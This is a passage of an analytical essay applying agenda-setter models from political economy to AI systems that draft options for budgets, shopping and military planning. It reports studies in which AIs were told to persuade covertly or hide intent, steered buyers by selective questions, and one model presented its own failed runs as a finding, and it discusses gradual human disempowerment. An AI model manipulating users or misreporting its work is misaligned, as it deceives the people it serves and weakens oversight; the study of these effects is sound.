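| 5 | 159 | 32 | 25 | 23 |
| 10 | 308 | 153 | 100 | 87 |
| 15 | 433 | 405 | 225 | 180 |
| 25 | 833 | 625 | 625 | 417 |
| 40 | 833 | 790 | 1,600 | 747 |

Letting the expert choose freely beats an uninformed choice until his bias reaches about 29. It also beats a veto with a fallback of 50 until his bias reaches 25, the level at which his advice becomes worthless. With a smaller bias, the veto does more harm than good, because the principal is tempted to hold out for 50 when the expert's proposal is close to what she needs.

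Mylovanov shows that she can avoid this by choosing a different fallback. If the bias is 10, the best fallback is 90. Suppose the expert learns that her ideal is 40 and proposes 50. She can infer from the proposal that her ideal is 40, and she accepts because 50 is much closer to it than 90. If he proposes more than 90, she refuses, and the budget is 90. He therefore gets his own ideal when it is 90 or less, and 90 otherwise. She does slightly better than if she let him choose any budget, because the cap stops him from overspending when her ideal is high.

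A fallback of 90 can serve the principal well even though her ideal averages 50. As in the 1978 model, the setter gets his own ideal whenever the fallback lies beyond it. But here his ideal moves with hers, so when he gets it, she benefits from what he knows. The closer their aims, the more extreme the fallback should be, so with a bias of 5 it should be 95.

This arrangement is better for her than choosing uninformed until the bias reaches 50, half the range of her uncertainty. For it to work, she must know which way the expert leans and set the fallback before he proposes anything. Mylovanov proves that, under fairly general conditions, a veto with the right fallback can reproduce any outcome she could get by giving him a fixed list of permitted decisions. A veto can fail to do this if he leans one way in some circumstances and the other way in others, because no single fallback is then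 extreme enough on both sides.

Some legislatures design their fallbacks. Under one British procedure, a regulation written by ministers becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. In an American appropriations law for 2006, Congress set aside $340 million for a system to register foreign visitors, but held back $160 million until its committees approved a spending plan. If they rejected the plan, $180 million was still available for the system.

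An ordinary veto can also serve the principal better than full delegation when the risk is bad projects rather than slightly excessive ones. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) models an agent who drops low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out because the principal might veto them. If such projects are common enough, the veto is better than delegation at any level of agent bias the model allows.

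In that case, the principal has to decide which projects to allow. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers analyzed this question in 2010 for a principal who can examine the project an agent proposes but can't see which others he could have proposed. They found that she may gain by forbidding some projects that are better for her than no project.

For example, suppose an official can always propose a stadium, which is worth 2 to the principal and 6 to him. He also has a 60% chance of finding a repair program worth 10 to her and 4 to him. If she allows both, he always proposes the stadium and she gets 2. If she forbids the stadium, he proposes the repairs whenever he finds them, and she gets 6 on average. She should allow the stadium only if his chance of finding the repairs is below 20%.

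In this example, the ban works however strongly he prefers the stadium, as long as he would rather propose the repairs than nothing. His bias matters much less than it did when only he knew the right budget, because the principal can judge each project herself. But the ban is hard to stick to, like the random rejections described earlier. When he finds no repairs and offers the stadium, she would rather accept it than get nothing. If he expects her to give in, he will stop proposing repairs.

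### Experiments in which an AI narrows the choice

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to nearby healthy tiles. An AI scored every burning tile by how much of the forest it estimated that putting the tile out would save. The player could choose only among tiles with high enough scores and could not override this restriction.

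A number ε between 0 and 1 controlled how many tiles the player could choose from. The system rescaled the scores so that the best tile had a 1 and the worst a 0, then allowed every tile whose score was within ε of the best. If four tiles had scores of 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0, an ε of 0.1 would allow the first two and an ε of 0.25 the first three. With ε at 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε at 0 she usually had little choice but to follow the AI.

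The system also added a small random amount to the scores of all tiles except the best. Without it, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly admit a new tile and change the results sharply. With it, the average result changes gradually, so a test of one value also gives information about its neighbors. The researchers used this to search for the best value efficiently:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and test the midpoint of each over several games.
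2. Drop any interval whose result is too far below the best one for it to be likely to contain the best value.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half, and test the new midpoints over more games.
4. Repeat until the budget of games runs out.

When they ran this search on the study's results, it found the best value with fewer games than testing evenly spaced values would have needed.

Players did best when ε was around 0.1. Measured by roughly the number of tiles lost to the fire, they did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone.

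Most of that improvement came from the AI. Going by the two figures, the AI alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people did. The players' judgment added a small gain, which was statistically significant but may be partly luck, because Straitouri and colleagues tried many values of ε and reported the best. Still, the players improved on the AI without having to decide when to trust it, which people often find difficult. The result comes from one simple game, and the researchers question how far it generalizes.

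The AI also had the same goal as the players. The researchers trained it to save as many tiles as possible and paid a bonus to the players with the highest scores for saving tiles. In the theory's terms, the setter's bias was zero, so the experiment provides no evidence about a drafter with other aims. An AI trained to protect one landowner's trees could have left out the tiles that mattered most to the player.

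The search for the best ε might have limited the damage, because it selects the value based on the player's results. If the AI's scores were bad enough, the search would move toward 1 and restore the player's full choice. But this works only if someone can measure how well the principal's decisions turn out. Burned tiles are easy to count, but a minister may not know for years whether the option she chose was good, and may never know how the omitted options would have done.

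In a second experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024, *Give Me a Choice*) studied how a restricted choice feels to the person making it. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos of the drone in trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and had seven seconds after each to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but people could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. The researchers presented the restriction as an AI's recommendation and made sure the right action was available in every video except the last, where every action led to a crash.

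People with only one available action decided better and faster than the other groups. This was almost guaranteed, because the only action they could select was the right one. Faas and colleagues caution that the benefit would shrink if the AI made mistakes, since people tend to follow bad recommendations too.

The same people felt less autonomous than everyone else, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. Both gaps grew over the ten videos, which took only about ten minutes of supervision. Their motivation didn't differ measurably, though it might over months in a real job. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. Autonomy may improve performance, or people who are doing well may feel more in control.

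The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in how autonomous they felt or in their overall accuracy. This helps a designer who wants to remove bad options without making the job feel pointless, but a setter with other aims can also take advantage of it, because two options may be enough to make the principal feel that the choice is hers. Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices", which make people feel autonomous without giving them any real influence.

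## AI systems that draft the options

The AI in the wildfire game was trained to save the same trees the players wanted to save. An AI that drafts budgets, shortlists or battle plans may not share its principal's goals as closely. According to the theory, it will have the most power over her if it is consistently biased in one direction, has no rival drafter, can predict what she will accept, can make refusal worse for her, and drafts proposals she can't easily judge. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others, and it differs a lot between a shopper with time to look around and a commander under attack.

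A veto over the AI's actions is not enough to remove this power. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) separates the feasible options, Y, from the ones the system shows, S, as in the school budget list. A system that alone decides S can leave options out, rank some so low that they rarely appear, or attach reasons that favor one. This happens before the principal uses her veto, so a system that can't carry out any action may still have a large effect on the outcome.

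### What people choose from an AI's list

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly promoted a random fifth of the books people saw. Some people used a search engine that put the promoted books at the top. Others chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some chats the AI listed promoted books first but described them neutrally, and in others it had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

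The detection score in the table is the percentage of a person's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How people chose | Picked a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, promoted books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, promoted book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
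| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with AI told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a promoted book 20% of the time. Listing promoted books first in a chat had little effect, but when the AI was told to persuade, people picked them nearly three times as often as they did with search. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people picked.

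The AI wrote an average of 67 more words about promoted books than about the others. It was also more likely to describe the others flatly or with caveats. Those two habits predicted the choice of a promoted book better than any form of praise. But the AI chose when to use them, so the link may partly reflect that it used them more with people who were already leaning toward a promoted book.

This is closer to advice than to agenda control, because the other books stayed on the list. The experiment can't show what would have happened if the AI had left them out. The stakes were also low. When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, roughly two-thirds took the dollar, although books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. People who would trade their book for a dollar probably don't care much which book they get, which makes them easy to steer.

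The share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the AI had steered people to books they liked much less, more of them should have taken the dollar, so it seems mostly to have moved people between books they liked about equally. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade.

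AI recommendations can also sway high-stakes decisions about other people, such as hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. People given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. That figure is the maximum, so it doesn't show how often people usually follow a biased AI.

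A general experiment on AI advice is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average, bringing choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

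Where a decision had a right answer, people who talked to the AI were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so useful information explains at least part of why choices came closer together. Any remaining change could come from the AI pushing everybody toward the option it favored.

Data from real shoppers show that an AI's answer can strongly affect which products people look at. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the company Scrunch AI, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. They looked at people who hadn't visited a store in the past week and whose assistant then named a specific product there. If these people opened any product page at that store within a day, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer 44% of the time. When the researchers substituted an answer somebody else had received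 to a similar request, the match rate fell to 1.5%.

The assistant was still far from deciding what people bought. Only about 2% of its answers were followed by a visit to the named product within a day, and the data don't include purchases. Some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked, although shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in their own messages.

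### Where a lean comes from

A language model that repeatedly favors the same kind of option can affect the principal in much the same way as a superintendent who wants a larger budget, even if the model has no comparable goal.

Some of these biases have nothing to do with merit. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to ones written by people or other models, even when the quality is equal. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An employer who sees only the shortlist has no way to notice this bias.

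Models also tend to favor one side on policy questions. *BiasLab* found that they did so consistently on workplace topics such as remote work, and every model it tested favored using AI in hiring. A manager who asks a model for recruiting options may therefore get a list that favors using AI. But the test measured models' responses to single statements, and a tendency found there may have little effect on a full option paper.

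Product lists show a less predictable kind of bias. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, repeatedly asked six models to recommend products in five categories, including coffee makers and hiking jackets. The models left out many established brands and tended to feature most prominently the brands that people often searched for or discussed online. The lists also changed when the researchers repeated the same request. The superintendent in the 1978 model would propose 80 every time, but a principal who asks an AI system several times may see options she missed the first time.

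An AI can also pass on someone else's bias. Its owner may tell it to favor sponsors, as in the book experiment, and Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. Sellers may be able to influence it without the owner's help. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents. When the researchers made the products more alike, viewing order significantly affected the choices of 13 models, which usually favored the second product they viewed. Adding certain persuasive sentences shifted the agents' choices by more than 50 percentage points. People in a comparison group were much less sensitive to such cues. Order shifted their choices by only 4 points, which could have been chance.

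An AI that compiles a shortlist from web pages therefore sets the agenda for the person who reads it, while itself choosing from options that sellers have presented. Even a person who resists sales tactics well may still get a shortlist that reflects those tactics, because the AI responded to them first.

### What the AI knows and what it asks

An AI that knows more about its principal can serve her better, but it can also push her closer to the worst option she would still accept. In the book experiment, the AI linked promoted books to a reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did other books, and readers were more likely to choose a promoted book in conversations where it did this more. Knowing a reader's tastes could have helped the AI find the best match, but it also gave the AI reasons to recommend a book that the researchers had picked at random.

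An assistant can also steer by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a platform that earns more when customers choose a particular product. Suppose a buyer cares most about a laptop's battery and somewhat less about its screen. The sponsored laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery. The assistant asks only about the screen, and the buyer truthfully says she wants a sharp one. A separate ranking program, which has no information about sponsorship, then recommends the sponsored laptop because it best matches her answer.

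The setter in the 1978 model gains by knowing the principal's ideal exactly, whereas the platform here gains because the ranking program receives only part of the buyer's ideal. An inspector who examined only the ranking program would find nothing wrong. The paper's test is synthetic, so it doesn't show how often real buyers would mention the battery themselves. Buyers who know what matters to them may well do so, but someone buying an unfamiliar product may assume the assistant has asked about everything important.

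### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI drafters in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so an officer would need some expertise to catch them.

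The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, ranged from rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The AI took less than a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes.

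The comparison favored the AI in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* explains that the organizers deliberately gave the officers unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Everybody received about 20 pages of background material, which people under stress tended to forget or misremember, while the company behind the best system had converted all of it into a form its software could use. The 97% figure is for only the best of several tools, none of which was ready for real operations, and drafting plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process. But officers do have to plan under pressure with too much to read, so the AI's advantage may be real even if the gap is smaller in familiar work.

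These figures measure the speed and quality of the plans but don't show whether commanders' choices shifted. To test that, an experimenter would have to give some commanders a list drafted by an AI and similar commanders a list drafted by staff, then compare their choices. An AI could score 100% for viability with ten workable plans that all rely on air strikes, while leaving out every alternative.

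A commander who dislikes the AI's ten plans can get ten more in seconds, so she loses almost nothing by refusing one list. But if she distrusts the AI itself, her fallback is to wait a quarter of an hour or more for her staff's plans. In an emergency, that delay may be worse than a mediocre plan. The enemy's speed creates this pressure to accept the AI's plans, even if the AI does nothing to add to it.

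The fallback may also get worse as staff lose practice. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy institute, warns in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people who depend on AI may no longer have the skills to take decisions back. If the staff's plans get worse, the commander will accept worse plans from the AI, just as a resident accepts a larger school budget when the fallback drops from 20 to 10. DASH-3 lasted only two weeks, too short to test this.

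Military use has since moved beyond experiments. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that lets a user select a target detected by AI and compare the available ways to strike it, for example by how long each would take. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced more tools, called Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says that the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

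That assurance covers the commander's decision but not the list of options. If the agents choose which developments to report and which responses to offer, a commander can be in charge of every decision and still never see some alternatives. Supervising the agents may also be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official who isn't directly involved in the program expects governing all the department's agents to be nearly impossible.

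Speed makes it harder to look beyond the list. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, discusses claims that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers could have shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, and RUSI warns that people have misunderstood the part AI played. But a military that wants to keep up such a pace has little time for officers to send a list back and ask what else is possible. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

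Commanders can keep more control by giving input before the AI drafts any options. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that lets leaders at several levels mark up a shared map to show the AI what they want. This should help when an AI has misunderstood its instructions, but it will help less if the commander knows too little about the situation to rule anything in or out.

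### What the AI leaves out

A careful officer can check whether the plans on the list will work, but she may have no reason to suspect that another plan has been left off.

An AI can leave out an option by accident, without favoring another. Suppose it is comparing three school sites for a board and can't open the file on one. If it recommends one of the other two without mentioning the problem, the board will probably assume that it considered all three. Telling the AI to report whatever blocked its work might prevent this, but the board would still depend on the AI to follow that instruction.

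People are also poor at noticing when an AI steers them among options they can see. In the book experiment, only 22% of the people the AI openly tried to persuade reported any bias. Most of those who did could tell which book it had promoted, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all. A missing option gives people even less reason to suspect bias than a lukewarm description does.

### Alternatives on request

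The best reason to doubt that an AI drafter will control the person who decides is that she can ask it for more options. In the earlier example, searching for a better budget than 75 took effort that a resident valued at 10 points and could bring her 25 points closer to her ideal, so the search was worthwhile only if she put her chance of success above 40%. If an AI cuts that effort to 1 point, the search is worthwhile at any chance above 4%. The superintendent can then no longer rely on her being too busy to look, or on a padded list convincing her that the search is over.

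Adding options can change decisions a great deal. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 moral dilemmas that each offered two choices. They added two options to each dilemma, a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted and one that approached the problem differently. People shown all four options chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, so a drafter who offered only the original two would usually have left out the option they preferred.

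An AI can write such alternatives well. When Choi and colleagues compared alternatives written by people and by three AI models, evaluators generally preferred the AI's, although some were less feasible in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a simpler example of how AI can be useful. A navigation system detects a closed road and proposes other routes, which gives a choice to a driver who would otherwise have sat in traffic. In DASH-2, the AI offered ten plans in place of the staff's three. If enough of the ten were workable and different from one another, the commander had more freedom than before.

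Responses to the same moral dilemmas suggest being cautious about letting AI models screen the alternatives. People chose the added options at nearly the same rate whether a person or GPT-5 had written them, but fifteen AI models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large, and it fits Xu's finding about résumés. A model that cuts a long list of ideas down to four may remove the human-written ones first.

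A principal also has to know what to ask for. Malthouse and colleagues found that some brands missing from the ordinary lists appeared when a request included distinctive cues about them. Someone who simply asks for a good jacket, without knowing what makes an obscure brand special, may therefore never learn that the brand exists. Asking a second AI may help if it leaves out different options. Boudreaux writes down his ideas before he consults a model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

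Easier drafting also can't replace the right to propose. An AI can write a school budget of 50 for any resident, but if only the superintendent may put a budget on the ballot, the resident still has to choose between his proposal and the fallback. AI drafting helps much more in a company or ministry, where the person in charge may propose whatever she likes and has depended on her staff only because drafting takes time and knowledge. For her, AI could turn a rule that was closed in practice into an open one, which would weaken the staff's power as agenda setters. This may be AI's largest effect on agenda power so far.

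Shoppers' behavior supports this more hopeful view. Iannelli and Ai found that people kept looking around after an assistant recommended a product. They viewed two or more products in 31% of the store visits that followed a recommendation, compared with 26% of their other visits, and they ran about as many web searches that day as usual. These shoppers had time, other sources and a tolerable fallback in buying nothing, whereas a commander in the middle of an attack may have none of these.

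### Whether small influences add up

Even if each recommendation has little effect, thousands of them might gradually narrow what people consider. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) presents a toy simulation of this, in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions with the same average reward. Random outside influences change how much she values each action, but she keeps using all four over 10,000 choices.

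The researchers then added an AI that estimates which action she values most and recommends it. Each recommendation slightly raises the value she places on that action, by 1/200 the size of a random influence. She eventually chooses only one of the four actions. The random influences largely cancel out, while the AI's small pushes accumulate, and 10,000 of them in the same direction equal 50 random influences in that direction. The more she values an action, the more often the AI recommends it, which raises its value to her further. When the AI used only her original values, her choices still narrowed, but more slowly.

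This AI never lies, knows the simulated person's values and aims only to help her, so the simulation shows that an AI can remove options without having a goal of its own. But the researchers assumed the crucial step, that recommending an action makes people value it more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to an AI moved people away from their initial leanings, although each conversation concerned a single decision. Losing three options also doesn't harm the simulated person, because all four give the same reward. It would harm her if her circumstances changed and she needed an action she no longer considered.

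Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, look at groups instead of individuals. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to model which coalitions can settle a matter if their members agree. They call such a coalition decisive, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

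The five residents who vote on the school budget make a simple example. Any three of them can pass a proposal, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The model describes three ways in which AI could erode the residents' power:

- Disenfranchisement removes people from the decision. If the town let software make three residents' decisions for them, only two residents would still have a say.
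- Enfranchisement gives AI systems a share of the power. If AI systems held two of the five votes, only one of the ten minimal coalitions would be entirely human.
- Agenda control leaves every vote with the residents but lets an AI decide what they vote on. Three residents who want a budget of 50 can't pass it if the AI never puts it on the ballot.

Agenda control is the hardest of these to see because an observer who counted votes would find no change. To detect it, she would have to count the drafter as a member of every coalition that needs a new proposal. In the example, the residents could still block a change without the AI, but they would need it to make one.

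In the model, agency erodes toward an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux describes AI systems as being in control at that point, so they would have to agree to give power back. But a human dictator would produce the same structure, with a coalition of one, so we can't tell whether AI is responsible by counting coalitions without also measuring who belongs to them. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, which is useful but ambiguous for the same reason that a high acceptance rate is.

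Agenda control is only a small part of a broader argument, known as gradual disempowerment, that researchers set out in 2025. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to protect their influence in others. Those who have lost their economic importance, for instance, may find it harder to get laws passed to protect them. All this could happen without any AI seizing power or any single step looking dangerous. The researchers argue that the loss of human influence could be global and permanent, and might even end in human extinction.

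In the 1978 model's terms, the argument is largely about the fallback. Workers can refuse a bad offer because a strike hurts their employer. If AI can do their jobs, the employer loses little when they refuse and can offer them less. More options wouldn't solve this, because an AI could draft workers an excellent alternative plan in seconds and they could still have no way to make anyone adopt it.

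The argument is right that relying on people's formal right to decide has a weakness, but its conclusion follows only if AI replaces people in nearly all the roles that give them influence and voters fail to protect themselves while they still can. AI could also help voters notice the danger and organize against it. The shopping and military evidence doesn't settle any of this, because it covers only months and concerns people who can still turn down an AI's proposals. The argument is about what happens over years as institutions come to need those people less.

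## Ways to limit and measure a setter's power

Suppose a superintendent wants a budget of 90 and a principal wants 50. If only the superintendent may propose a budget, the result is 80, because the principal would rather accept 80 than fall back to 20. Each row of the table changes one part of that arrangement, but the superintendent wants 90 in every row.

| Change | Outcome | Her distance from 50 |
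|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 |
| She may amend the proposal | 50 | 0 |
| The fallback rises to 40 | 60 | 10 |
| A second drafter also wants 90 | Up to 80 | Up to 30 |
| A second drafter wants 60 | 60 | 10 |
| A second drafter wants 10 | 50 | 0 |

A promise to refuse anything above 60 would also produce 60, if she could keep it. These figures exclude the time, expertise and drafting effort the change would require of her.

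### The right to amend

If rewriting the proposal costs nothing, she replaces 80 with 50. But suppose that writing a different budget, and checking that the schools could run on it, takes effort that she values at 10 points. She will then accept 60 rather than do the work, so the superintendent proposes 60. In general, if the effort is worth c points, he gets

50 + min(c, 30).

Once c reaches 30, the right to amend is worth nothing to her, since she could refuse the proposal and be no worse off.

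AI drafting tools lower c, but probably by less than they lower drafting time, because a principal who has an AI write her amendment still needs someone who can catch its mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group. The best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, and a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. One model ran a pilot experiment with a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the AI systems it was testing.

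A proposal may also lose some of its value when she amends it. In *Competitive Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts model drafters who work to improve the quality of one proposal. Suppose the superintendent has planned the staffing and bus routes for his own budget, and this work is worth 15 points to her but is useless at any other figure. He can then propose 65 even if she can freely amend it. Hirsch and Shotts call this informal agenda power because no rule gives it to him.

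The right to amend doesn't help with a matter that never comes up. If the fallback is 70, the superintendent proposes nothing, so the principal also needs the right to put the budget on the agenda herself. Amendment rights may also leave her with less expertise to draw on, because a committee that expects the legislature to rewrite its bill has less reason to investigate. Thousands of residents can't rewrite a budget in the voting booth, so a school district would have to hold a meeting or let residents petition for a rival budget, and either would take time.

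### A better fallback

Raising the fallback from 20 to 40 lowers the outcome to 60 without anyone writing a second proposal. Oregon's safety net worked in roughly this way. Somebody still has to write the law or prepare the default plan beforehand, and guess what the principal will want.

The best fallback is the decider's own ideal, because the setter then has nothing to threaten her with. A wrong guess at that ideal does limited harm. If her ideal is 50, a fallback of 40 or 60 leaves her 10 points away, and any fallback between 20 and 80 is at least as good for her as the original 20. But a fixed sum that suits her this year may be badly out of date in ten years, so somebody has to keep revising it.

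Outside public budgets, the fallback is often whatever the principal's own people can produce without the setter. A commander whose staff still write plans regularly can turn down an AI's list and use one of their plans instead, which is why Boudreaux's warning about lost skills matters. This takes hours of staff time, and she will never use most of the plans.

### A second drafter

Suppose two drafters each submit a budget, and the principal picks the one she prefers or keeps the fallback. If both drafters want 90 and both propose 80, neither has a reason to undercut the other, because an offer of 79 would win but the drafter who made it would rather have 80. Both could also end up proposing a lower figure, such as 65, and stay there because neither can win by asking for more than the other. But both prefer 80, so they have good reason to settle on it.

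If the second drafter wants 60, he proposes 60 and wins. The superintendent could beat that only with a budget between 40 and 60, which he would like even less than 60.

If the second drafter wants 10, the superintendent's 80 loses to an offer of 21, which loses to 78, which loses to 23, and so on until both propose 50. Any other budget is worse than 50 for one of them, so they can't collude on a different one unless one can pay the other or trade favors on another issue.

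A rival with an ideal between 50 and 80 therefore brings the outcome down to his own ideal, while one with any ideal below 50 brings it down to 50. An extremist on the other side can help the principal more than a moderate on the superintendent's side. Hirsch and Shotts find something similar when drafters also compete on quality. Competition forces drafters to write policies that are better for the decision maker, most of all when their aims diverge, because drafters who care intensely about the outcome work harder on their proposals. But competition also duplicates effort, since the loser's work may be useless for the winning proposal.

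Two drafters who both want 90 may still compete if each cares about winning for its own sake. Suppose budgets come in whole points, winning is worth an extra b points to each drafter, and the principal breaks ties by tossing a coin. A drafter who undercuts an equal offer by one point loses 1 point on the budget but raises his chance of winning from a half to certainty. He gains if b is more than 2, and the two will then undercut each other down to 50. Romer and Rosenthal note that economists typically justified the median-voter result with a similar contest, in which two candidates each do best by offering the median voter's ideal. Consultants bidding for a contract may behave like those candidates, but two departments of the same government often have no prize to compete for.

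According to Miller and Moe, the two main reforms that Niskanen's followers recommended were competition among suppliers and contracting work out to private firms. Eavey tested competition in the laboratory by letting more than one setter make proposals to three-person committees. Duplicating the bureau was not enough to make the outcomes more efficient. Whether competition worked depended on the number of setters and how much they could communicate with committee members. Eavey also questions the common assumption that bureaus will compete whenever they get the chance. The example with two ideals of 90 shows why they might not, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason.

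A second source can also help by telling the principal things that the setter hasn't. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2016) reports laboratory experiments in which two informed committees advised a legislature under either an open or a closed rule. The committees' information improved the legislature's decisions even when interests conflicted.

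### An AI as the second drafter

A second AI draft is easy to get, but it does little to check the first if both come from the same model. A model biased toward expensive budgets will tend to produce them in both drafts.

Retraining a model from a different random starting point adds little independent judgment. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges trained this way from the same base model. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only as much as 0.11 of an independent judge.

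Models from different companies can be surprisingly similar too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation. By this formula the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

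GPT-4o is an old model now, but a newer fact-checking experiment also found that models from different developers can make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Replacing a single AI judge with a team of drafters and a reviewer raised the score by 10 points where the team's errors were least like the judge's, and by 3 points where they were most alike. This comparison covers only six combinations of models, but it suggests that a principal should test how differently two models err before she relies on one to check the other.

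Two models that make the same mistakes might still favor different budgets, but if they share a blind spot, they will leave out the same options when drafting. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason step by step before answering produced similar ideas. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but no model of either kind proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, without being asked. A scientist who wanted one would have had to request it, even if she consulted several of these models.

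The principal can try to create a real rival by telling the second model to draft for somebody who wants the smallest workable budget. But if each model drafts only once, she may get a choice between 80 and 21, which leaves her almost as far from 50 as before. The rivals have to see each other's offers and revise them. If each revision moves one point closer to her ideal, it takes 30 revisions to get from 80 to 50. Human staff might need weeks for this and an AI minutes, but someone who knows what she wants must judge each round. It is also an open question how hard a model works for a side it has merely been told to take.

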